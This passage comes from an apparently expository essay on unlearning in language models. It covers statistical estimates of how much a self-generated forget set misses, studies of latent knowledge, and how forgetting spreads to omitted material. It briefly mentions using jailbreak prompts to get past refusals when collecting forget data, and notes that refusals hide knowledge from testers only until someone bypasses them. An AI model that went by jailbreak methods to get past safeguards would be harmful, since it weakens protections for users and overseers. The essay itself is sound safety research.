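Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their knowledge, and that counting the unseen part can change which model appears to have the most. For example, ChatGPT-4o produced the names of fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but has a higher estimated total.

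The team tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many theorems would appear only in that part. Across 100 random shuffles, the predictions closely matched the true counts. The hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, so the test is good evidence for predictions up to *t* = 3 but little evidence for predictions at *t* = 100.

The theory doesn't support extrapolating that far either. Orlitsky and colleagues score predictions by squared error, scaled so that always guessing half the maximum possible number gets 0.25. For 600,000 draws and *t* = 100, they guarantee only that this kind of smoothing will score below about 0.83. Real samplers may be much easier than the worst case, but nobody has shown this.

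Li and colleagues chose *t* = 100 partly because the estimates levelled off at around *t* = 80, which suggests that few theorems remain beyond that point. However, the formula levels off whatever the data. As *t* grows with *k* fixed at 8, the prediction approaches

8 f1 − 28 f2 + 56 f3 − 70 f4 + 56 f5 − 28 f6 + 8 f7 − f8

This is an eighth-order version of the jackknife in Schmitz and Rahmann's review. By *t* = 80, the weight on f1 has reached 7.6 of its final 8. The chess table shows the same effect with *k* = 4, where the smoothed prediction rises only from 157 at *t* = 100 to 160 at infinity. A power-law sampler with endless new variants would produce the same flat curve.

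The large weights also make the totals very sensitive to chance. At *t* = 100 and *k* = 8, a theorem that appeared three times adds about 52 to the estimate, and one that appeared four times subtracts about 65. If one theorem had appeared four times instead of three, the total would have fallen by about 118, which is nearly the whole gap of 125 between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5. If ten theorems had appeared at each count from one to eight, Eriksson's variance formula would give a standard error of about 335, compared with the estimate of 487 unseen theorems for ChatGPT-4o.

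Some of the estimates contradict each other, probably for this reason. The estimated total should have gone up when the team accepted lemmas, laws and other results as well as theorems, but it fell from 241 to 203 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 515 to 478 for Gemini. Mistral's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but 1,276 for all diseases.

### Variety is not knowledge

A more basic problem is that the totals probably don't measure how much mathematical knowledge a model has. The estimates are 1,331 known theorems for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 241 for DeepSeek-V3 and 201 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last two are far more capable models, and it is very hard to believe that they have less mathematical knowledge than the Llama model.

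Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly the same list every time, so requesting 600,000 names revealed little about what else it could name. It named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 responses and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem 29,982 times. Its eighth most common theorem appeared in about 90% of responses.

A smaller sample may also have contributed to Claude's result. Its most common theorem appeared 5,008 times and three others appeared 4,994 times each, which suggests about 5,000 usable responses instead of 30,000. If so, a prediction for a hundred times as much sampling also covers far fewer responses for Claude than for the other models.

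In another experiment, Li and colleagues used the same formula to measure how varied a model's answers are. They asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having. DeepSeek-V3 gave seven distinct answers and the small Llama model gave 770, the same order as for theorems. Claude gave 133. But when asked about uses for language models, Claude gave 696 distinct answers, the most of any model, so variety depends heavily on the prompt.

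In the team's own checks, the estimated totals rose when they gave clearer instructions, asked for more names per response, raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, or turned truncation off. The model learns no new theorems from these changes, so the totals are better read as estimates of what one sampler would eventually produce than of how many theorems the model knows.

That is still useful to someone building a forget set. If the model gives nearly the same list every time, the developer knows that more draws will add little and that a different prompt is needed. But it would be a mistake to report the low total as a sign that there is little to unlearn.

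### Comparing two samplers

Using a second prompt also gives another way to estimate the total. Suppose the first sampler has found 400 openings. A second prompt, which asks for openings that might surprise a club player, produces 300, and 240 of these are already on the first list. The first sampler has therefore found 80% of what the second one found. If that is also its share of all openings, the total is 400/0.8, or 500. In general,

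estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Biologists call this method capture–recapture. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many in a second catch are marked. The method assumes that the two samples are independent, so an opening found by the first sampler must be no more likely than any other to be found by the second.

Two prompts to the same model will usually violate this, because both easily produce famous openings. Imagine 1,000 openings, of which 100 are so famous that both prompts always produce them. Each prompt has a 20% chance of producing any one of the other 900, independently of the other prompt. Each will produce about 280 openings, and about 136 will be on both lists. The estimated total is 280 × 280/136, or about 576, which misses more than two-fifths of the openings.

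The size of the error follows from the probabilities. If *a* and *b* are the chances that the first and second samplers find a given opening, then with large numbers of openings

estimated total ≈ true total × (average *a* × average *b*) / average of (*a* × *b*)

When openings that are easy for one sampler are also easy for the other, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. Leaving out the famous openings reduces this bias. In this example, the remaining lists have 180 openings each and 36 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 900. Real openings do not divide neatly into famous and obscure, so some bias will normally remain.

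The estimate can also be too high. If the second prompt tells the model to avoid well-known openings, the overlap will be artificially small. If it forbids everything on the first list, there will be no overlap and the formula will give an infinite total. Such a prompt may work very well for finding missing variants, but the developer can't use the overlap it produces to estimate how many there are.

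Spangher and colleagues used more varied sources to estimate how many useful prompt instructions their search had missed. They pooled instructions from the web, from a language model's direct suggestions and from prompts that another program had optimised, then applied the bias-corrected Chao1 formula to the counts. They limit their estimate to instructions that these sources could produce but had not yet produced. Likewise, an opening that neither of the developer's prompts can elicit would not affect any of the three numbers in the capture–recapture formula, however well the model has learned it.

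## Why variants that are rare in sampling may be easy to reach in use

Every estimate so far applies to a particular sampler, but users don't draw from that sampler. Someone who has just lost a game to the Sodium Attack will ask about it, even if the model rarely generates it unprompted.

### From the sampler's odds to the user's

Let p_j be the probability that the sampler produces variant *j*, and let q_j be the share of users' requests that concern it. The developer wants to know how often a request will concern something missing from the sample, which is the sum of q_j over the unseen variants. Writing each q_j as p_j × (q_j / p_j) gives

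share of requests about unseen variants = sum of p_j × (q_j / p_j) ≤ *R* × missing mass

where *R* is the largest ratio q_j / p_j among the unseen variants.

A ratio of 20 is easy to reach. The sampler might name an unseen opening once in 15,000 answers, while a popular chess video leads one user in 750 to ask about it. If *R* is 20, the estimated missing mass of 0.6% allows up to 12% of requests to concern unseen openings. The 95% upper limit of 5.7%, from McAllester and Ortiz's formula, becomes 114%, which is uninformative. Even the tighter limit of 0.9% from fresh draws becomes 18%.

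The true share reaches this bound only if every unseen opening has the same high ratio. In general, the share equals the missing mass times the average ratio, with each unseen opening weighted by p_j. That average can be below 1. If the public asks about the Sicilian even more often than the model mentions it, unseen openings come up in fewer than 0.6% of requests.

But someone trying to get a particular thing out of the model can make every request about it. If the sampler names an opening once in 15,000 answers, the ratio is then 15,000 and the bound is useless.

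A little context from the user can also make a rare output much more likely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of memorised text in which each token, a word or part of a word, has a 90% chance of following correctly. The model has a 0.5% chance of producing 50 such tokens in a row. If a user pastes in the first 25, the model has to produce only the other 25, and the chance rises to 7%, about fourteen times as high.

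If p_j is zero, the ratio has no upper limit and no bound exists. This can easily happen with knowledge that the model has.

### Settings that hide variants

Truncation is the clearest cause. At each step, top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, for example 40 out of a vocabulary of 32,000. A text that needs even one token outside the top *k* has zero probability of being sampled. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, often 90%.

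In the first chess example, twenty famous openings shared 95% of the answers, and 500 obscure ones shared the other 5%. Suppose for simplicity that the model picks the opening in a single step. Top-p sampling at 90% would keep only nineteen of the famous openings, which have a combined probability of 90.25%. After a thousand draws, each of the nineteen would have appeared about 53 times. There would be no singletons, so the estimates of the missing mass and the number of unseen openings would both be zero. Both estimates would be right about the truncated sampler, but the model can name 501 other openings.

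A low temperature has a similar but less absolute effect. It raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Combined share of the 500 obscure openings | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.37% | 1 in 134,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.011% | 1 in 4.5 million |

At a temperature of 0.5, a thousand draws would probably contain none of them.

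Users may sample with different settings from the developer's. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) notes that they are generally free to choose how they sample, and shows that no single setting is best for every text. Raising *k* gives some chance to tokens that had none, but it takes probability away from tokens that were already allowed.

Refusals also keep variants out of the sample. If a model declines most questions about pathogens, few of its answers will contain anything to count. The answers that do may be the mildest, because models are more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Xu and colleagues use jailbreak prompts when building a forget set partly for this reason.

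### Answers that repeat themselves

Training a raw language model to be a useful assistant usually makes its answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this change through Olmo 3, an open model family with checkpoints from each stage of training. They sampled sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. The standard assistant kept 34% of the raw model's variety, and a version trained to reason before answering kept 38%. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers among the sixteen, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

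Almost all of the reasoning version's loss of variety came when it learned to imitate examples written by two other models. This happened before preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters like and is often blamed for the loss. The standard assistant lost 38% of the original variety at the imitation stage and another 23% in preference training. Models that skipped both stages and had only reinforcement learning kept 93%.

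Varied wording can hide the loss of variants. In story writing, a measure of variety in vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 for the raw model to 0.80 for the reasoning version, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who judged a forget set by Self-BLEU could therefore see the score improve while variants disappeared.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which do not need to be unlearned. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. The models also kept their underlying ability. Every version solved 94–97% of a set of school mathematics problems at least once in sixteen attempts, so repetitive output is poor evidence that a model knows little.

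Training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, the output can be more varied than the text it should imitate.

What happens to the rare answers matters more here than average variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote fifty metaphors about time, the results formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with fifteen newer models and had a language model record what each of the 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, but there were 37 different comparisons, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven responses each.

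Most of the rare comparisons appeared only when a model offered several metaphors to choose from, which mainly five of the fifteen models did. In total, 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in a response that gave just one metaphor. A developer who sampled only single metaphors would have found eleven comparisons and missed the other 26.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that similarity scores overstate repetition. The original study counted two responses as convergent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8, but 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt also passed that threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

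Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured variety on a much larger scale. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts per topic, and split the responses into 70 million claims. Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top forty pages of a web search, although the range has grown over the past three years. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, which fits the implausibly high estimate of a small Llama model's knowledge of theorems.

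To compare models fairly, the team estimated each sample's coverage from f1 and f2 and cut the samples down to the same coverage. Coverage means the share of a model's own output that the sample represents. A model that keeps making the same few claims reaches high coverage quickly, so a sample with high coverage can still miss much of what the model knows.

### Knowledge that sampling does not reach

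In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models encode answers that they never generate. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and used a language model to grade them.

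They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether a proposed answer is right. The probe was trained on other questions, so it could not have learned the test answers during training.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The team then added the correct answer to the candidates. The probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sampled answer was wrong. Under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

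More sampling would not have helped much. On the questions about authors, the last 200 of one model's 1,000 answers added only 0.3 percentage points to the total probability that the sample covered, so a developer could reasonably have stopped there.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. (The model did sometimes answer "Volvo", which the marker also accepted.)

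Recognising an answer is a weaker ability than producing it, and some of the 9% may be luck, especially where the model gave few different wrong answers. But recognition can still help someone who has a list of candidates, and they don't need a probe because they can ask the model whether each one is right. In all twelve combinations of model and question type, asking the model separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of generating them did. Asking is less reliable than using the probe. For example, Gemma gave the correct "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same 98% chance of being right.

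The probe results come from fairly small models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without examining their internals. They ran two kinds of test using WikiProfile, a benchmark they built from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia.

A model counted as having *stored* a fact if, given the passage leading up to the fact, it could either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. It counted as able to *recall* the fact if it could answer all four of a set of questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the original text and two in reverse. For example, one question asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and its reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To succeed on a task or question, the model had to be correct in more than half of eight attempts.

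The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. The gap was widest for rare facts. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
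| Share of all facts that are stored but not recalled without reasoning | 35% | 15% |

Facts from the least visited pages were thus more than twice as likely to be stored but not recalled in response to a plain question. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that such models could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts. A developer who samples without reasoning to save money will therefore miss facts that a user can get with reasoning switched on.

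The recall test is stricter than the storage test, which makes the gap between storage and recall look larger. A model that answers three of the four recall questions perfectly still counts as unable to recall the fact. Even the least visited Wikipedia pages cover things somebody found worth writing about, so storage may be much lower for more obscure facts.

Every question in both studies names the subject. Building a forget set by free recall is harder, because the model must also come up with the subject. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, free recall covered fewer than a fifth of the facts the model had learned.

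Some evidence suggests that larger models are better at listing what they know. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, asked models to write down everything they knew about specific topics, and all the models they tested could do so with sufficient scale. More recently, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, asked open models to list every member of sets drawn from authoritative sources. The models scored only between 5 and 37 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omissions and false entries. These scores don't show how much the models knew but left out, because the omissions also include things the models never learned.

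### The same formula with two kinds of tester

This problem also arises in software testing. Böhme applied the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many generated inputs to other software. A variant here is a kind of program behaviour, and its probability is the chance that the fuzzer generates an input that triggers it.

As an example of a useful guarantee, Böhme suggests an upper bound of one in 100 million on the chance that the fuzzer's next input finds a vulnerability. Suppose a vulnerability appears only when a certain field contains one particular four-byte value. A fuzzer that fills the field at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting that value, well below the bound, but an attacker who has read the code can enter it on the first try.

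Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use the same formula, f1/n, but each of their draws is a beta tester's encounter with a bug, so a bug's probability is the share of users who run into it. As they point out, ten bugs in an obscure configuration menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. A developer deciding whether to release the software cares about these probabilities, which a fuzzer cannot provide.

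This works only if the data record actual encounters with bugs. A public bug list usually has one entry per bug, however many people encountered it, so nearly every bug looks like a singleton. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic crash reports instead. They also say their method needs no model of how people use the software, but that is true only because the beta testers stand in for the users. The estimate will be wrong if the two groups behave differently.

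For a language model, the equivalent of crash reports would be a random sample of real conversations about the target concept. A developer could use the questions in them as prompts and estimate the missing mass of the answers. The estimate would reflect what ordinary users ask, but not what a few determined people might ask, since those people may be absent from the logs or too rare to affect the average.

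Refusals make this worse. In the beta-testing paper, one bug can stop users from reaching others, and the estimate covers the software with the first bug still in place. If a developer then fixes that bug, the users it stopped can reach the others. Similarly, if a model refuses every tester who asks about a pathogen, the testers will see none of what it knows about the pathogen, and the estimate will be accurate only as long as nobody gets past the refusal.

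### Making the sampler more like its users

A developer can remove the zero probabilities by turning off truncation and sampling at a temperature of 1, the settings that gave Li and colleagues the most theorems. But some variants may still be very unlikely. The developer needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing a variant with a probability of one in a million. Sampling unlikely tokens also produces more invented items, so the developer has more to check.

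Varied prompts can do much more, particularly if they ask about different parts of the concept. In chess, for example, White has twenty legal first moves. Suppose the developer writes a prompt for each, asking for an opening that starts with that move, and picks one of these prompts at random for every draw. The prompt for 1.Na3 will nearly always produce the Sodium Attack, so it will come up about once in twenty draws instead of once in many thousands.

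Pooling prompts in this way also limits *R*. The pooled sampler uses each prompt a twentieth of the time, so every opening is at least a twentieth as likely under the pooled sampler as under any single prompt. *R* is therefore at most 20 for someone who uses one of these prompts with the same settings. If the pooled missing mass is 0.6%, at most 12% of the answers to any one of the prompts would be new.

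The guarantee covers only prompts in the pool, and it weakens as the pool grows. With 200 prompts, *R* could be 200, and the developer would have to reduce the pooled missing mass to 0.06% to get the same 12%.

Rewording a prompt without changing its subject seems to help less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, which leaves more room for rare ideas. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could easily be due to chance. Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing a question made no significant difference to whether a model could recall a fact, while reversing the question's direction often did. A developer should therefore ask both which moves begin the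 Sodium Attack and which opening begins with 1.Na3.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model generates text cannot by itself restore lost variety. However, they tested this by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. They did not try prompts about different parts of a subject, so their result is not strong evidence against using such prompts.

They do suggest another source of varied samples, the raw model from before assistant training, which its developer normally still has. It has probably learned much the same facts and gives far more varied answers, though it may make more mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this for unlearning.

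Samples from other companies' models are less attractive. For each query, *Artificial Hivemind* took the 50 most similar responses out of 1,250 from 25 models and found that they came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that about 22 models would have contributed if they all drew from the same distribution. If the models' answers had nothing in common, only one would have. Different models' answers therefore partly overlap. The bigger problem is that another model's text may contain things the target model never learned, which can damage the target model during unlearning.

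If the developer knows roughly what users ask about, it is also possible to correct the estimate. In the leave-one-out argument for Good–Turing, each singleton counts as one new answer. Counting it q_j / p_j times instead gives

estimated share of requests about unseen variants = (1/n) × sum of q_j / p_j over the singletons

With 60 singletons in 10,000 draws and an average ratio of 5, the estimate is 3%. Statisticians call this method importance weighting. *Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (2018) combines a related idea with species estimators, for cases where a model's training data differ from the data it will receive in use.

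The correction fails for openings that are much more common in use than in sampling, which is where the developer needs it most. Suppose 1% of requests concern an opening that the sampler produces once in a million draws, so its ratio is 10,000. In 99% of samples of 10,000 draws, the opening never appears and adds nothing to the estimate. In the other 1%, it appears once and adds 100 percentage points. The estimate is right on average, but nearly every individual sample gives a wrong one. If truncation has reduced the opening's probability to zero, the opening never adds anything to the estimate.

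### Checking against an outside list

The most direct solution is to test the original model on a list of openings from a reference work, rather than rely on the openings it happens to generate. The developer asks about each opening by name and by its moves, records which ones the model describes correctly, and calculates the share of those that are missing from the forget set. If the model describes 700 openings correctly and the forget set contains 350 of them, half are missing, regardless of the Good–Turing estimate.

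The list doesn't need to be long. With a random sample of 200 known openings, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The questions are also fairly cheap to run. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of running their full set of tests on a frontier model at about $500.

A developer with access to the model's parameters can also calculate how likely the sampler was to produce each missing item. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that the probability of an exact text after a given prompt can be computed in one pass through the model, without sampling. The developer can therefore find p_j even for openings that would take millions of draws to appear, but must add up the probabilities of all the ways to write the name. A probability of exactly zero shows that truncation removed that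 wording, and a very small one suggests that a more specific prompt is needed.

The result depends on how the developer measures what the model knows. In the WikiProfile tests, Gemini 3 Pro counts as knowing 94.5% of the rare facts if completing a passage is enough, but only about 60% if it must answer every question without reasoning. For unlearning, the more generous test makes sense, because a user needs only one way to retrieve a fact.

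Reference works favour well-known items, so a forget set will probably look more complete than it is when compared with a published list. There may be no list for a private person, and a thorough list of dangerous techniques would itself be dangerous to compile.

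## Whether forgetting spreads to variants left out of the data

A variant missing from the forget set is a problem only if the model still has it after unlearning. Training on passages about the Sicilian Defence changes parameters the model also uses for other openings, so it could remove the Sodium Attack as a side effect. If this spillover were complete, unlearning a few famous openings would remove them all, and a developer could ignore the missing mass. If there were no spillover, every opening the sampling missed would survive.

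Researchers have found results close to both extremes.

### Facts omitted on purpose

Kim and colleagues tested spillover directly in their sixty-step experiment with the invented authors from TOFU. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ten facts about each of twenty chosen authors and twenty facts about each of the other 180. Their forget set contained five of the ten facts about each chosen author and omitted the other five. They used gradient ascent without a retain loss. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

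| Steps | Facts in the forget set | Omitted facts about the same authors | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 48 | 0.327 | 0.637 | 0.669 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The omitted facts faded, but facts about unrelated authors faded almost as much, so nearly all of this was general damage to the model. A developer who looked only at the omitted facts could easily have mistaken the damage for spillover. One way to separate the two is to calculate

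spillover = (unrelated − omitted) / (unrelated − forget set)

This ratio is 0 if omitted facts fare no worse than unrelated ones, and 1 if they fare as badly as facts in the forget set. At step 60 it is 0.034/0.346, or about 10%. At step 24 it is slightly negative, so the 10% may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues make the same comparison with the gradient dot products that they used to explain the damage from invented facts. Subtracting the rise in loss for unrelated facts gives two measures for one small step:

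- targeted forgetting ≈ step size × (forget · forget − forget · unrelated)
- spillover ≈ step size × (forget · omitted − forget · unrelated)

Dividing both measures by step size × (forget · forget) makes 1 equal to the full rise in loss on the forget set. The team calculated them for three self-generated forget sets, counting the known facts each set missed as omitted. Targeted forgetting was 0.57 for free recall and 0.97 for both the RWKU-style set and CONFS. Spillover was 0.03 for free recall, −0.01 for the RWKU-style set and 0.00 for CONFS. With free recall, the step raised the loss on unrelated facts 43% as much as on the targets, and on omitted facts 46% as much. With CONFS, both figures were about 3%.

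These numbers cover only one step, but the team also recalculated spillover throughout the sixty-step experiment, and it stayed near zero. Other work on making models forget people is broadly consistent with this. Li and colleagues, who built the memory graph, cite a 2025 study in which many methods for making a model forget a whole person behaved as if they targeted only the listed examples.

Forgetting may spread less easily than usual between facts about invented authors, though. The model learned each fact by rote from a few questions and answers, and knowing where an imaginary author was born does not help it predict what the author's parents did for a living. The model had also memorised the omitted facts as thoroughly as the others, so the experiment does not show what happens to facts it knows only weakly.

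### Small forget sets that work as well as large ones

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found what looks like extensive spillover. They compared unlearning hazardous knowledge with random subsets of the WMDP forget sets to unlearning it with the full sets. The table gives the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%.

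| Forget set | Biosecurity, representation misdirection | Biosecurity, negative preference optimization | Cybersecurity, representation misdirection | Cybersecurity, negative preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Full set | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 31.8% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 26.7% | 32.8% |

Leaving out 95% of the data made almost no difference. Three more complex ways of choosing the 5% did little better than choosing at random. The model also kept most of its general knowledge. With representation misdirection as the unlearning method, its score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 58.5% to 57.5% with the full biosecurity set and to 56.7% with the random 5%.

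The small subsets needed more passes. With 1% of the biosecurity data, representation misdirection took over seventy passes to match one pass through the full set. Seventy passes through 1% of the data amount to 70% as many examples as one full pass, so the total amount of training was similar, but the model did not need the variety of the full set.

Pal and colleagues think a few keywords may explain this. They had a language model pick out the words in each subset most closely related to biosecurity, and training on those words alone for 300 passes achieved most of the effect. When they gave an unlearned model the start of a passage about bacteria in urine samples, it continued with strings of symbols and fragments of words. Training seems to have disabled the model on biomedical text in general, so it would probably also fail on a pathogen that the forget set never mentioned.

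They found a similar effect with MUSE, a benchmark for removing the text of news articles and the Harry Potter books. After unlearning from a small part of the text, models also became much worse at reciting the full set, most of which was left out of the unlearning data. But the models may have become worse at reciting any text. In the exact-passage experiment by Jha and colleagues, models could reproduce 99.4% fewer passages from the target works after unlearning, but also 86.3% fewer from other works.

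In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked 30% of the words or word fragments in each WMDP text in the forget set, or had the model rewrite the texts. After unlearning with representation misdirection, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 32.3% with the original texts, 33.8% with the masked ones and 31.4% with the rewritten ones. Unlearning got noticeably worse only when they masked more than about 30%.

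This is good news for self-generated forget sets because it suggests wording matters little, but it is weak evidence about omitted variants. Every document still contributed most of its text, and in the example that Wang and colleagues give, masking left 89% of the important words in place. A pathogen in the original forget set would nearly always have been in the masked one too.

*RapidUn* (2025) comes closer to testing omissions, because it measures how often trigger phrases, including some left out of the forget set, still produce an unwanted behaviour after unlearning. With gradient ascent, the rate was 25% for triggers in the forget set and 13% for unseen ones, compared with 83% and 42% for the weakest method tested. Both rates were about 70% lower with gradient ascent, which suggests that its effect carried over almost fully to unseen triggers. However, all the triggers presumably led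 to the same behaviour, so removing that behaviour would deal with all of them at once.

### Separate facts and shared subjects

The most natural explanation for these conflicting results is that the facts about the invented authors are unrelated to each other, while topics in hazardous biology are connected. Two texts on virology share vocabulary and background knowledge, so their gradients should point in similar directions. Pal and colleagues suspect this too, writing that the effect might diminish significantly if the forget examples were independent of each other.

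Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *The Erasure Illusion*. They made models unlearn a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and the WMDP biosecurity texts, then tested each model on sentences related to the forget set but absent from it. To make these sentences, they trained a copy of the original model further on the forget set, looked for sentences this training made more likely, and rephrased them until their embeddings were far from those of the forget set.

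The team scored both kinds of sentence on seven measures of forgetting, across three models and two unlearning methods, giving 42 comparisons for each dataset. The derived sentences scored as less forgotten by more than half a standard deviation in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, but in only 15 each for the toxic comments and the biosecurity texts. This is consistent with a novel consisting largely of separate facts and scenes, while biosecurity texts overlap more with one another.

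But Jia and colleagues compare the sentences' scores after unlearning without subtracting their scores from before. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to a novelist's, so the derived sentences may have started with better scores and lost just as much. The team also searched for sentences that would expose weaknesses in the measures, so their results do not show how well a typical omitted sentence survives unlearning.

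In a smaller experiment, they trained a model on twelve novels and their fan fiction, then made it forget one of the novels. The fan fiction was in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so it is a natural example of omitted material. Its sentences looked less forgotten the further their embeddings were from the novel. If this reflects a real difference in forgetting, then forgetting spreads less to more distant text, and it may spread least to rare variants because they tend to have the least in common with famous ones.

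But separate facts can also disappear together. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked it about other things, such as the year the space shuttle Challenger first flew. In the table, a fact about the disaster counts as known if the model gives it in response to any of fifteen wordings of a question. The last two columns give average accuracy.

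| Method | Disaster facts, direct questions | Disaster facts, reversed questions | Other facts about the shuttle | Distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 100% | 44% | 47.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0% | 8% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Negative preference optimization | 16% | 92% | 16% | 38.0% |
| Representation misdirection | 4% | 100% | 0% | 44.8% |
| JensUn (trains the model to refuse) | 0% | 12% | 0% | 43.2% |

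With representation misdirection and JensUn, the model lost all the other shuttle facts but hardly anything about distant topics. This is strong spillover that general damage to the model cannot explain.

The cause seems to be that the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set of this training data, so the model could satisfy both parts of the loss by failing whenever it saw the word. The models trained with these methods could not say which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", though the original model could. Peleg and colleagues also built a training set whose retain part included other facts about the shuttle and unrelated uses of the word. With this set, average accuracy on everything the model should have kept rose from 23.8% to 45.2% for gradient ascent with a retain loss, compared with 51.1% before unlearning.

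This may also help explain the result with the invented authors. Kim and colleagues' sixty-step experiment had no retain loss, so nothing rewarded the model for distinguishing the chosen authors from the rest, and the damage was general. With a retain loss, the model could easily use an author's name as a cue, and it might also forget facts about that author that were left out of the data. Nobody seems to have tested this on the facts omitted from that experiment's data.

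For chess, the retain set could matter as much as the forget set. If the retain set contains no chess, training may tie forgetting to chess vocabulary in general and remove the Sodium Attack along with the Sicilian. If the developer adds ordinary chess writing so that the model can still discuss the game, this spillover will probably shrink. If that writing mentions the Sodium Attack, the retain loss will preserve the model's knowledge of it.

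Forgetting that depends on a cue is also fragile. After representation misdirection, the model gave only 4% of the disaster facts when a question named the disaster, but when given a fact and asked which event it described, it answered correctly every time. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) likewise found that existing methods worked poorly on rephrased questions and questions requiring one extra reasoning step.

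### The training objective

Jha and colleagues show how much the choice of unlearning method can change the result on the same data. They applied three methods to their keyword-search and exact-passage forget sets, including SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization, and UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted words. The table gives the reduction in the number of passages the model could reproduce, averaged over three models.

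| Method | Keyword search: target works | Keyword search: other works | Exact passages: target works | Exact passages: other works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | 100% | 84.9% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | 100% | 84.1% |
| Representation misdirection | 32.8% | 35.5% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

The keyword-search data almost eliminated recitation of the target works with UNDIAL but had little effect with SimNPO, so a developer who tried only SimNPO would have concluded that the data were nearly useless. In every row where recitation of the target works fell sharply, recitation of the other works did too.

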